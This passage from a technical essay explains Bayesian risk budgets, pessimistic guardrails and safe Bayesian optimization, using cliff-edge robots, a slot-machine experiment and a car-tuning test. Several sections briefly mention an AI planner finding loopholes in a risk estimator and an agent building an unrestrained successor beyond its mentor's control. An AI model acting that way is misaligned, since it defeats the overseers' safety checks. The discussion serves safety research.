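An agent needs L only to infer the risk in one situation from the risk in another. An agent with a belief about where the edge lies can calculate each action's risk directly. Under the belief it gets from the map, the risk of stopping at 8.2 metres is 5%, and a steep rise farther along the path doesn't change this.

### A budget for believed risk

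Suppose the robot's designers accept a total risk of δ for a whole mission. They split δ across the steps, allowing a risk of δ_t at step t. Before each step, the robot calculates r_t, the probability that its planned action causes a catastrophe, given what it has observed so far. If r_t exceeds δ_t, the robot picks a safer action, such as stopping earlier or asking the surveyor.

The total risk is then at most δ. Averaged over all the observations the robot might have made by then, r_t equals the probability, judged before the mission, that step t causes a catastrophe. This average cannot exceed δ_t because r_t never does. A catastrophe during the mission must happen at some step, so

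Pr(catastrophe) ≤ E[r_1] + … + E[r_T] ≤ δ_1 + … + δ_T = δ

The proof holds for any sharpness of the posterior, any number of dimensions in the situations and any policies the mentor might follow. It requires exact updating by Bayes' rule and, at every step, at least one action within the allowance. The designers don't have to fix the allowances in advance, as long as the risks the robot takes in any single run add up to no more than δ.

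A robot that stops at 8.2 metres every day records a 5% risk on the first day and none afterwards. If it moves from 8 to 9 metres in 10-centimetre steps, the risks it records add up to 28%. Judged from the map, its chance of falling somewhere along that metre is 25%, so this total slightly overstates the danger. If a surveyor gives exact answers, the robot can avoid recording any risk by acting only where all surviving policies agree.

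When the belief is bell-shaped, a very small risk allowance requires little extra distance. A budget of 1% spread evenly over a million steps allows a risk of 10⁻⁸ per step, so the agent must stop 5.6 posterior widths short of the estimated edge. For a billion steps, the margin is 6.7 widths. If new readings reduce the posterior width from 1 centimetre to 1 millimetre, the margin for a million steps shrinks from 5.6 centimetres to 5.6 millimetres, while L rises from 40 to 400 per metre.

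The guarantee limits the average risk over the worlds the prior describes. If a million robots visit different cliffs, with edges distributed as the prior assumes, a risk budget of δ = 1% means at most about 10,000 of them fall. The risk at one particular cliff can be higher. But if the prior gives the true world weight w, that world contributes w times its own risk to the average, so its risk is at most δ/w.

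Suppose the robot considers 4,000 edge positions a millimetre apart and gives each a prior weight w of 1/4,000. With δ at one in a million, the risk of falling is at most δ/w, or 0.4%, wherever the edge is. The designers choose w before the first reading, so this bound stays the same as the belief narrows. Spread over a million steps, the smaller δ allows a risk of one in a trillion per step, which raises the required margin from 5.6 widths to 7.0. No ordinary test of a laser can show that its error model is accurate at probabilities that small.

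### The best place to stop

The robot also has to weigh risk against the picture it came for. Suppose each metre closer to the edge is worth 1 and a fall costs 1,000. If the robot moves forward a little, it gains the distance moved and loses 1,000 times the increase in risk. It should advance until the two are equal, so at the best stopping point

slope of p = benefit per metre / cost of a fall = 0.001 per metre

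This holds for every posterior width s. (A bell-shaped belief has the same slope at a second point, equally far beyond the estimated edge, but that is the worst place nearby to stop.) For a bell-shaped belief, the distance from the best stopping point to the estimated edge is

s · √(2 ln(1,000 L)), where L = 0.399/s

L appears in this formula only inside a logarithm. The last column of the table gives the upper bound on risk found by taking the small risk at a point 10 centimetres farther back and adding L × 0.1.

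| Posterior width, s | L per metre | Stops short by | Believed risk | Risk added by the L-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.40 | 3.46 m | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 |
| 0.1 m | 4.0 | 0.41 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| 0.01 m | 40 | 0.046 m | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 (vacuous) |

As s falls from 1 metre to 1 centimetre, the risk falls by a factor of about 130, but the L-based bound gets 100 times worse. This is because L is the slope at the estimated edge, which the robot never reaches. The slope stays at or below 0.001 along the robot's path to its stopping point, so the last 10 centimetres add at most 0.0001 to the risk, however sharp the belief is.

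Better knowledge also greatly reduces the expected loss relative to a robot that knows exactly where the edge is and stops there. Counting both the lost distance and the risk of falling, this loss is 3.7 with a width of 1 metre and 0.048 with a width of 1 centimetre.

A finite penalty for falling does not limit the total risk. At a risk of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per cliff, a robot that visits a million different cliffs would fall about twice on average. The 1% budget would keep it 5.6 centimetres from each estimated edge instead of 4.6, making a fall at each stop about 200 times less likely.

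### When the belief is too confident

All these figures depend on the belief being right. Suppose the robot believes that the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but the real figure is 50 centimetres. It stops 4.6 centimetres short of the estimated edge and calculates a two-in-a-million risk of going over, but the real risk is about 46%. If it had known the real standard deviation, it would have stopped 1.8 metres short, at a risk of about 0.013%.

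Much smaller mistakes are also dangerous. If the real error is 2 centimetres instead of 1, the robot falls about 1.1% of the time, roughly 5,000 times as often as it expects. At 3 centimetres, it falls 6% of the time. The robot whose memory holds the same laser reading 100 times believes its error is 10 centimetres when it is 1 metre, so it stops 41 centimetres short and falls 34% of the time.

Underestimating the measurement error does far more harm than overestimating it. A robot that assumes an error of 2 centimetres when the real error is 1 stops 4.3 centimetres farther back than it needs to and loses 0.043 as a result. A robot that assumes 1 centimetre when the real error is 2 loses more than 10 on average. With stakes like these, it makes sense to widen the belief whenever the measurement error is in doubt.

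Widening the posterior by a fixed factor does little to protect against an error shared by all the readings. The prior has to allow for the laser being consistently wrong. If the robot allows for a constant offset with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, its posterior width never falls below 30 centimetres, however many readings it takes with the same laser. L then stays below 1.34 per metre, and the robot stops about 1.1 metres short. To get closer, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as readings from a second instrument.

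*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument for AI systems in general. Several explanations usually fit the same data, and a system that settles on one of them can make predictions that are wrong and overconfident. The paper therefore proposes a system that keeps a probability distribution over competing theories, with more weight on simpler theories that fit the data.

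In the theorems on asking for help, the agent doesn't use any belief about the edge, so no overconfident belief can mislead it, but it needs far more queries.

### Why a narrow belief is more sensitive to errors

Sprungk's finding that a narrow belief reacts more strongly to errors in the prior or the likelihood is based on an upper limit on how much the posterior can change. This limit depends on the evidence, Z, which is the average of the likelihood over the prior, with the likelihood scaled to equal 1 at the edge position that fits the data best. A low Z means that the data fit only a small part of what the prior allowed. The total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors.

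*A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) halves this limit to 1/Z. The map's prior is spread evenly over 4 metres, so when the belief has narrowed to 1 centimetre, Z is about 0.0063 and 1/Z is about 160. Suppose a mapmaker moves 0.1% of the prior's weight from the far end of the range to the exact spot where the readings centre. Before any readings, this changes the belief by 0.1%. After the readings, the 1/Z limit allows a change of 16%, and the actual change is about 14%.

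More data can even turn a small error in the prior into a certain fall. Suppose the edge is at 10 metres, but because of a faulty old survey, the robot's prior rules out any edge between 9.96 and 10.01 metres, a stretch that held only 1.25% of the original prior. After a million laser readings with an error of 1 metre each, the posterior is about 1 millimetre wide. A robot with the original prior would stop about 5 millimetres short of the edge. But with the altered prior, the closest position to the true edge that the robot still considers possible is 10.01 metres, so it treats the ground up to there as safe and drives over the edge.

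Sprungk uses the same kind of construction to explain why this does not contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the prior stops mattering as data accumulate. That theorem applies only to priors that don't exclude the truth. An arbitrarily small change to the prior can cut out a tiny region around the true value, and the posteriors from the original and changed priors then concentrate in different places.

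An upper limit shows only that sensitivity can grow. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) adds lower limits, some of which also involve division by the evidence. It calls a posterior more concentrated if its evidence is lower, and more sensitive if the same error moves it farther, and it concludes that more concentrated posteriors are generally more sensitive. One exception is an error in the map about ground far from where the readings centre, which has almost no effect on a narrow belief. Evidence is also an imperfect measure of width, because the paper's formulas show that multiplying the likelihood by a constant changes the evidence but not the posterior. Sprungk's scaling removes that ambiguity for the laser.

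The factor 1/Z limits how far the robot's belief moves when the prior changes, while L limits how much the risk changes when the robot itself moves. For an even prior over a length D, 1/Z equals L × D, so the two rise together.

Both kinds of steepness matter if an error shifts the believed edge. A 1-centimetre shift changes the risk at the believed edge by 0.004 when s is 1 metre, and by 0.34 when s is 1 centimetre. At the stopping points in the table, the same shift towards the robot raises the risk by about 4% of its value when s is 1 metre, but multiplies it by about 75 when s is 1 centimetre.

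Total variation is a poor measure of changes in risks this small. With s at 1 centimetre, placing an extra 0.1% of prior weight just short of the robot's stopping point changes the posterior by only about four parts in a million, but this triples the believed risk there, from two in a million to six.

Few real systems can apply Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation is another source of error. Wang and Gorodetsky study systems that approximate the posterior after each observation and use the result as the next prior. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the total error after a given number of updates has an upper bound that is linear in the errors made at each update. They also find conditions under which a new observation reduces the error carried over from earlier updates. These bounds again depend on the evidence.

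### Listening to the most cautious credible theory

An agent's believed risk is an average over possible worlds, and the true world may be more dangerous than that average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the correct member is alone in expecting harm, the others outvote them. The committee can be certain of not underestimating the danger only if it adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate.

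Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by their posterior probability. They assume a countable list of theories, meaning one that may be infinite but can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which includes the true theory with some positive prior weight w. They then pick the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. If observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, then after enough of them the true probability of harm is never higher than this theory's prediction. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so an agent cannot tell whether it has enough.

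A second result also covers observations that depend on the agent's own actions. It relies on a property of Bayes' rule. If the data come from the true theory, one divided by that theory's posterior weight does not increase on average. This quantity is like a share price that doesn't rise on average. If the price often rose a hundredfold, an investor could buy at the start, sell after the rise and make money on average, which is impossible. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ × w, where w is its prior weight. In some constructed cases, it comes as close to that level as the theorem allows.

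The agent can therefore discard very implausible theories safely. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent keeps the true theory at every step, so the true risk of any action is at most the highest risk predicted by the theories it keeps.

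For the robot with 4,000 possible edge positions and δ = 1%, α must be just under 2.5 in a million. The list then extends about 38 centimetres on either side of the estimate when the posterior width is 10 centimetres, and about 4.4 centimetres when it is 1 centimetre. Each theory predicts a risk of either 0 or 1, so the robot stops short of every position on the list. With a probability of at least 99%, it never falls, however long it operates. This guarantee is stronger than the risk budget, which the robot uses up a little at every step. It also doesn't weaken as L grows, and it applies to the actual cliff instead of an average over the prior.

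It also depends heavily on w. If edge positions form a continuous range, each exact position has a prior weight of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. A millimetre grid avoids this only until the readings can distinguish fractions of a millimetre. The true theory also has to describe the laser correctly, including any constant offset.

Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show how badly an agent's beliefs can go wrong when the true theory is not among those it considers. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, 60% heads and 40% heads. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads over tails is ordinary, but it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of the first theory. As the tosses continue, the agent keeps switching forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

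#### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

They also tested these rules in a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps. Each option's expected reward depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories, which the prior weights equally. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the most attractive options are also the most dangerous. A guardrail program checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a limit C.

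A guardrail that used the average believed risk prevented all explosions when C was small but allowed many when C was larger. The performance of the guardrail that used the most cautious credible theory depended strongly on α. With α near zero, it kept many theories, blocked almost everything and earned little reward, but with α near one, it kept few theories, blocked little and often let the machine explode. At intermediate values of α, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the first guardrail.

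Satisfying the theorem with δ = 5% would require an α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is very restrictive. The choice of C also matters, because even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at C = 0.1. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a 10% risk at every step would end 93% of episodes early. Limiting the risk over a whole episode to 1% would mean setting C at 0.0004.

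The open problems they list include excessive caution, errors in estimating the risk, and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in the estimator. If an estimator badly understates the risk of one plan in 10,000, a planner that considers 100,000 plans will find about ten such plans, and they may look like the best ones available.

### Treating everything new as a possible catastrophe

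In the cliff example, the robot knows what kind of catastrophe to expect. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent whose designers cannot list the possible catastrophes. The agent ranks possible worlds by posterior weight and keeps those at the top until their total weight reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these worlds. If even that plan's worst-case expected reward is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act.

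Let E be any event that has never happened so far, such as driving past the 9.5-metre mark. Cohen and Hutter imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as E hasn't happened, both worlds predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can change the ratio between their posterior weights. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second world in its set and never chooses to be the first to cause E. The probability that it ever does so is at most

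(1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the prior weight of the second world. If w_E is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999.

This agent avoids the danger of a sharp but mistaken belief by never becoming certain about anything new. Suppose the surveyor has driven the robot to 9 metres, and thousands of laser readings put the edge at 10. The readings fit a world where disaster begins at 9.5 metres just as well as they fit the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot doesn't pass 9.5 metres until the surveyor takes it there. This caution keeps it safe even if the laser is wrong, but also stops it from using accurate readings of the last metre.

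The theorem requires a countable set of worlds that contains the true world and the altered world for each event in question. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. They also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. They give no rate for either result, and the agent requires far too much computation to build.

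*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds rates. In this version, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, −M. Once the agent expects high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor occasionally, and less often over time, to learn what the mentors can achieve.

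Their safety theorem involves no probability of failure. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. If M is at least 2^(K + c), where c is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each additional bit in K therefore doubles the loss M that the prior must allow. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

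Caution has a price in supervision. The expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is at most

M/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. This limit is finite however long the agent runs, but it can be enormous. With M at about a million, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about seven billion. Handovers for learning come on top of that, and their number grows roughly as T^(2/3), so their share of all steps goes to zero. The share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor also goes to zero.

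Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent avoids harmless novelties along with harmful ones. If a task calls for something none of the mentors can do, the agent may never do it. No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor could be powerless to stop.

### From an ideal belief to a trained network

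A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to estimate the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training such a network only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. The system withholds an answer if the network predicts that giving it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set threshold.

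They argue that a dangerous network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The probability that training produces such a network is at most the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of networks that are dangerous, taken over all levels of training error, before training favours some networks over others. The second is the most that training can multiply this share by. They argue that both are small as long as training never rewards a network for the effects of its predictions. The result covers only coordinated failures. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it excludes adversarial questions.

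Bengio and colleagues also address overconfidence in the 2026 paper. They assume that, as training continues, the network's answers approach the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives. They then prove that it becomes equally rare for the network to be very confident when the posterior is not. They suggest wider safety margins where the stakes are high, because some of these cases remain after finite training. A planner that searches for actions with a low predicted risk could make such cases much more common among the actions it proposes.

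These guarantees measure safety against the agent's posterior rather than the world. They explicitly leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect a hazard. If the posterior is overconfident, even a perfectly trained network would reproduce it, and the guardrail would rely on it.

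## Safe exploration with a measured safety margin: theorems and experiments

A robot can often measure how close it is to danger while it is still safe. A rover can measure the slope beneath it, and a self-driving car can measure how far it strays from its planned path. With such a graded safety value, a robot can explore without a mentor or a prior over where the danger lies. It still needs a Lipschitz constant, but this L limits how fast the safety value itself changes. This L is a fact about the world, so it stays the same as the robot learns.

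### Certifying one step at a time

Suppose the robot drives along an unmapped clifftop in fog. A sensor measures its clearance, the distance from its wheels to the nearest drop. The designers want at least 20 centimetres of clearance at all times. Clearance changes by at most one metre for every metre the robot moves, so L is 1 however sharp the edge is.

If the robot knows that its clearance is at least 70 centimetres, every point within 50 centimetres has a clearance of at least 20. More generally, let f be the safety value, h the threshold and ℓ(x) the lowest value at x that the measurements still allow. The robot can then certify as safe every point within a distance of

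(ℓ(x) − h) / L

from x. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built the SafeOpt algorithm for problems of this kind and tried it on movie recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. In most applications the points are settings of a machine rather than places.

SafeOpt computes ℓ(x) from a Gaussian process, which models the unknown function as random, with correlated values at nearby points. After each noisy measurement, the model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every point. ℓ(x) is the lower end of an error bar, equal to the estimate at x minus a suitable multiple of the standard deviation there.

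The safety argument is an induction that starts from at least one point the designers know to be safe. Suppose all points certified so far are safe and the error bars are correct. Then f(x) is at least ℓ(x) at any certified point x, and by the definition of L, f(x′) is at least ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| at any other point x′. The robot certifies x′ only if this lower bound is at least h, so x′ is safe too. Because the robot measures only at certified points, it never tries an unsafe one. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the error bars are correct at every point and every step. The chance of any violation is therefore at most δ, however long the robot explores.

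In the medical example, one patient's safe outcome gave no information about the next range of blood values, but a graded value does give information about nearby points. A reading with 50 centimetres to spare means that no point within 50 centimetres is dangerous.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to handle several safety values separate from the performance it tries to improve, and tested the method on a quadrotor. One such safety value is the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. A setting counts as safe only if it is certified on every safety value. The algorithm tries the setting whose values are most uncertain among those that might perform best or enlarge the safe region. They prove that after finitely many trials, it comes within a chosen accuracy of the best performance it can reach through certified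 steps, but it cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap.

### The price of a steep safety value

Suppose the robot has to explore a path of length D, and its lower estimate stays about m above the threshold. Each measurement certifies a stretch of length m/L ahead, so the robot needs about

L·D / m

measurements. For D = 10 metres, m = 0.5 and L = 1, that is 20. With a safety value that can change ten times as fast, it is 200. To explore a region in n dimensions, the robot needs roughly the nth power of these numbers, so in three dimensions the count rises from 8,000 to 8 million.

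On a fixed grid, a large L can stop exploration altogether. If the grid points are 10 centimetres apart and L is 10, the robot needs a slack of at least 1 to certify even the nearest neighbour, so with a slack of 0.5 it never leaves its starting point.

The count LD/m applies when only L is used to extend safety to new points. A Gaussian process can also extend it, because a measurement narrows the error bars some distance away. The basic method in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) visits any reachable point whose lower estimate is above the threshold, and uses L only to enlarge the safe region further. Its limit on the number of measurements depends on the required accuracy, the width of the error bars and the most information that a given number of measurements can provide, but not on L or the spacing of a grid. The method needs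 a different assumption, a bound on the function's norm, which is harder to justify than a value for L.

More data make exploration with a graded value easier. Suppose the true clearance is 70 centimetres, and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. With error bars of two standard deviations, a typical first reading gives a lower estimate of 30 centimetres, which certifies a step of 10 centimetres. After 16 readings, the lower estimate is about 60 centimetres, and the robot can take a step of 40 centimetres. L remains 1 throughout, whereas for a robot that reasons about a believed catastrophe probability, the same improvement in knowledge would multiply L by four.

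### When the only signal is a crash

The method fails if the robot has no clearance sensor and learns only whether it has fallen. The safety value then jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge, so L is infinite and the certified step has length zero. The robot also gets the same reading one centimetre from the edge as five metres away.

A designer might try to fill the gap with the believed catastrophe probability, which is graded. Suppose the robot may go wherever its believed risk is at most 0.01, and its belief about the edge's position is a bell curve of width s. From a point where the risk is almost zero, the certified step is 0.01/L, or about 0.025 times s. The table shows how this step shrinks as the belief sharpens. The last column gives the number of steps from a point 5 metres short of the estimated edge, assuming every step is full length.

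| Posterior width, s | L per metre | Certified step | Believed risk reaches 0.01 at | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.40 | 0.025 m | 2.3 m short of the edge | 107 |
| 0.1 m | 4.0 | 0.0025 m | 0.23 m short | 1,900 |
| 0.01 m | 40 | 0.00025 m | 0.023 m short | 20,000 |

With the sharpest belief, the robot could go a hundred times closer to the edge than with the widest one, but its certified step is a hundred times shorter. The actual number of steps is even higher, because the slack shrinks as the risk approaches 0.01. None of these steps is necessary, since a robot with a posterior can calculate the risk at its destination directly.

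### Experiments with unreliable error bars

SafeOpt's theory sets the width of the error bars from the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more strongly than the Gaussian process expects. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write that every implementation they know of replaces this calculation with a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations. That invalidates the guarantee. They tested how much this matters in practice.

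They first generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each one they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether error bars of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, part of the function fell outside the bars in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

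They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function. With error bars of two standard deviations, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe point. With error bars calculated from the correct norm and δ set at 1%, none did. When they set the norm to 2.5 instead of 10, the count was 1,338.

The next table gives their results for 100 functions with 10,000 runs each. Performance is how far the algorithm's final choice is above the threshold, as a share of the greatest distance possible.

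| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
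| Lipschitz-only variant | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

A designer who doesn't know the norm can't solve the problem by choosing a high estimate. With an estimate twice the correct value, two thirds of the runs got stuck at the start.

For each function, Fiedler and colleagues computed L by taking its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. L was therefore essentially correct in every run, and the violations came from error bars that were too narrow. The robot whose laser was less precise than its settings specified failed in the same way. A wrong setting in the Gaussian process can also make the error bars too narrow. When it was set for functions that vary over distances four times as long as the true ones, the worst function had violations in 943 of 10,000 runs, even with the correct norm.

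#### Safety without the Gaussian process

The Lipschitz-only variant, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. It assumes that no measurement is wrong by more than E. If the robot measures y at x, the true value there is at least y − E, so the robot certifies every point within (y − E − h)/L of x. The Gaussian process still decides which certified point to try next, but a bad model can now only waste measurements. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty instead of with probability 1 − δ.

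Repeated measurements still help because the robot keeps every certificate, so it can use the highest reading at each point. If the errors are spread evenly between −5 and +5 centimetres, the highest of 20 readings minus E is typically within half a centimetre of the true clearance.

In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E at twice the largest possible error. With a smaller E, a robot at a point barely above the threshold could get a reading below it and make a needless emergency stop. There is no theorem about how much LoSBO explores. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore in some contrived cases, although they never saw this happen.

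Their experiments don't test what happens when L is wrong. An underestimate would break the guarantee at once. Suppose the designers assume L = 1, but the safety value can fall by 2 per metre. When the value is 0.5 above the threshold, the robot certifies a half-metre step as safe, but over that step the value can fall by 1, to 0.5 below the threshold.

### Tuning a car on a test track

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety values and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. The controller had three adjustable parameters, each scaled to the range 0 to 1. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and after a simulated sideways jolt of 1 metre, its heading could change by no more than 0.2 radians per second.

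In simulation, they set L at 10 metres per unit of parameter for the first requirement and E at 0.1 metres. If the car strays by 1 metre at one setting, the slack is 0.9 metres, and this requirement allows a step of 0.09, or 9% of a parameter's range. They estimated L from a grid of points and knowledge of the system.

They simulated tuning with one, two and three parameters, with 100 runs for each version of the algorithm. Neither their method nor the SafeOpt version by Berkenkamp and colleagues caused any violations, so the simulations don't show that one is safer than the other. If the runs are independent, no violations in 100 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3% per run.

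They then tuned a real car, an Opel Astra, at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights. In the first experiment, they adjusted one parameter over 15 trials and improved the performance measure by 70%. In the second, they started from a setting found in the first, adjusted all three parameters over 13 trials and gained another 28%. No trial broke either requirement. For the first requirement, L was 4 with one parameter and 10 with three. For the second, it was 1.5, half the value in the simulations. They based these values of L on expert judgement and experience with the simulator.

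If each trial had a 10% chance of a violation, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 28 trials. A fault in the communication protocol also delivered some false measurements during the tests. The car's safe behaviour on those laps is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the theorem, because the guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than E.

### Estimating L from data

Clearance is an unusually convenient safety value when the robot chooses where to go, because geometry then fixes its L. This doesn't hold when the robot chooses a controller setting instead, as in the quadrotor and car experiments. A small change in the setting could turn steady driving into violent swerving, and geometry doesn't limit how fast clearance falls as the setting changes.

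Measuring slopes cannot provide the upper limit on L that safety requires, because the slope between two measured points is only a lower limit on L. Suppose the robot has explored 5 metres of ground and the safety value never changed by more than 0.4 per metre. The next metre could still contain a drop of 3. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that existing methods for estimating L need measurements, each of which must already be safe.

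The data leave out the places that matter most, because the robot avoids ground near the threshold until it has a value for L. If the safety value falls most steeply there, an estimate from the safe interior will be too low. Noise can make the estimate too high. If each reading can be wrong by 0.01, two readings taken 1 centimetre apart on level ground can give a slope of 2 per metre.

The norm is no easier to estimate than L. Fiedler and colleagues review many mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that can be used to derive an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Methods that use function values at finitely many points generally give only lower bounds, as they do for L.

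A bound on the norm is also a stronger assumption than a bound on L. With the most common type of Gaussian process, dividing the norm by the distance over which values typically change in the model gives an upper limit on L. For the functions in the first experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, this limit is 10/0.14, or about 71. But a limit on L doesn't limit the norm. On a ridge with a drop on either side, for example, clearance rises to a kink midway between the drops and then falls. L is 1, but no function with a kink has a finite norm in this type of model, so SafeOpt's guarantee wouldn't cover a clearance sensor on that ridge.

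*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulator and judging it case by case. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) avoids using L, which it describes as an additional critical hyperparameter, as a separate input and selects safe points directly from the Gaussian process. Safety then depends entirely on the error bars, which caused the violations in the experiments above.

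#### Algorithms from 2026

To visit a point it has certified as safe, a moving robot also needs a safe route there and a safe route back. Recent algorithms for such robots still require the designer to supply L.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a local average of all measurements within a distance λ. This is much faster to compute, but L, which already limited the certified step, now also widens the error bar by Lλ, because values at the edge of the averaging window may differ from the value at its centre by that much. More data shrink the rest of the error bar but do not reduce the Lλ term.

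They tested the method on a map of Martian terrain divided into 1,600 cells, of which a sixth were steeper than the safety limit of 29 degrees. Their robot never entered an unsafe cell. A competing method based on Gaussian processes entered one, and its exploration phase took 10.7 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.8 for theirs. They kept the settings from an earlier test on artificial terrain, L = 0.08 and λ = 1, so the permanent part of the error bar was 0.08, twice the standard deviation of the noise. Because safety depends on the tangent of the slope here, the robot could extend its safe region only from cells that looked gentler than about 25 degrees. L = 0.08 did no harm on this map, but the slope might change more sharply in another crater.

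Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (*Safe Stochastic Explorer*, 2026) study robots that skid, so an action can lead to several places. Their algorithm certifies a place only if the robot can get there and back without leaving safe ground, however it skids. They assume a known bound on the norm, and this bound is also the Lipschitz constant if the Gaussian process defines the distances.

### Learning without a mentor

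*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) adds a measured value to the setting of the theorems on asking for help and removes the mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. If it commits, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and it then sees a noisy version of the reward. It learns nothing from abstaining.

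Each situation is a list of n numbers, with the most familiar one at the origin, where committing has a positive reward. The distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The reward for committing has a known Lipschitz constant L, so at distance R the agent can lose at most L·R. This limit replaces the mentor, because the agent can use it to calculate the most it could lose from an experiment before trying it.

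The agent abstains everywhere outside a trusted region of radius ln T, where T is the number of steps. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward observed in each. It commits in each cube until the average is so low that the mean reward there must be negative, even allowing for noise and for variation within the cube. From then on it abstains in that cube.

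Regret here is the shortfall in total reward compared with an agent that always makes the better choice. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + r²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P

where r measures the noise and P is the probability that a situation lies outside the trusted region. As T grows, the region expands and P goes to zero, so the average regret per step does too. This takes a long time. In one dimension with L + r² = 1, and ignoring the hidden constant, the first term is larger than T until T reaches about 25 million. Up to that point, an agent that always abstains has a better guarantee, because it can lose at most 1 per step.

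The proof treats L as fixed. If L grew as T^a, this bound on average regret would go to zero only if a were below 1/(n+2), or one third in one dimension. The proof also contains a term with L², but it stays smaller than the others in this range.

#### Why caution is necessary and when it fails

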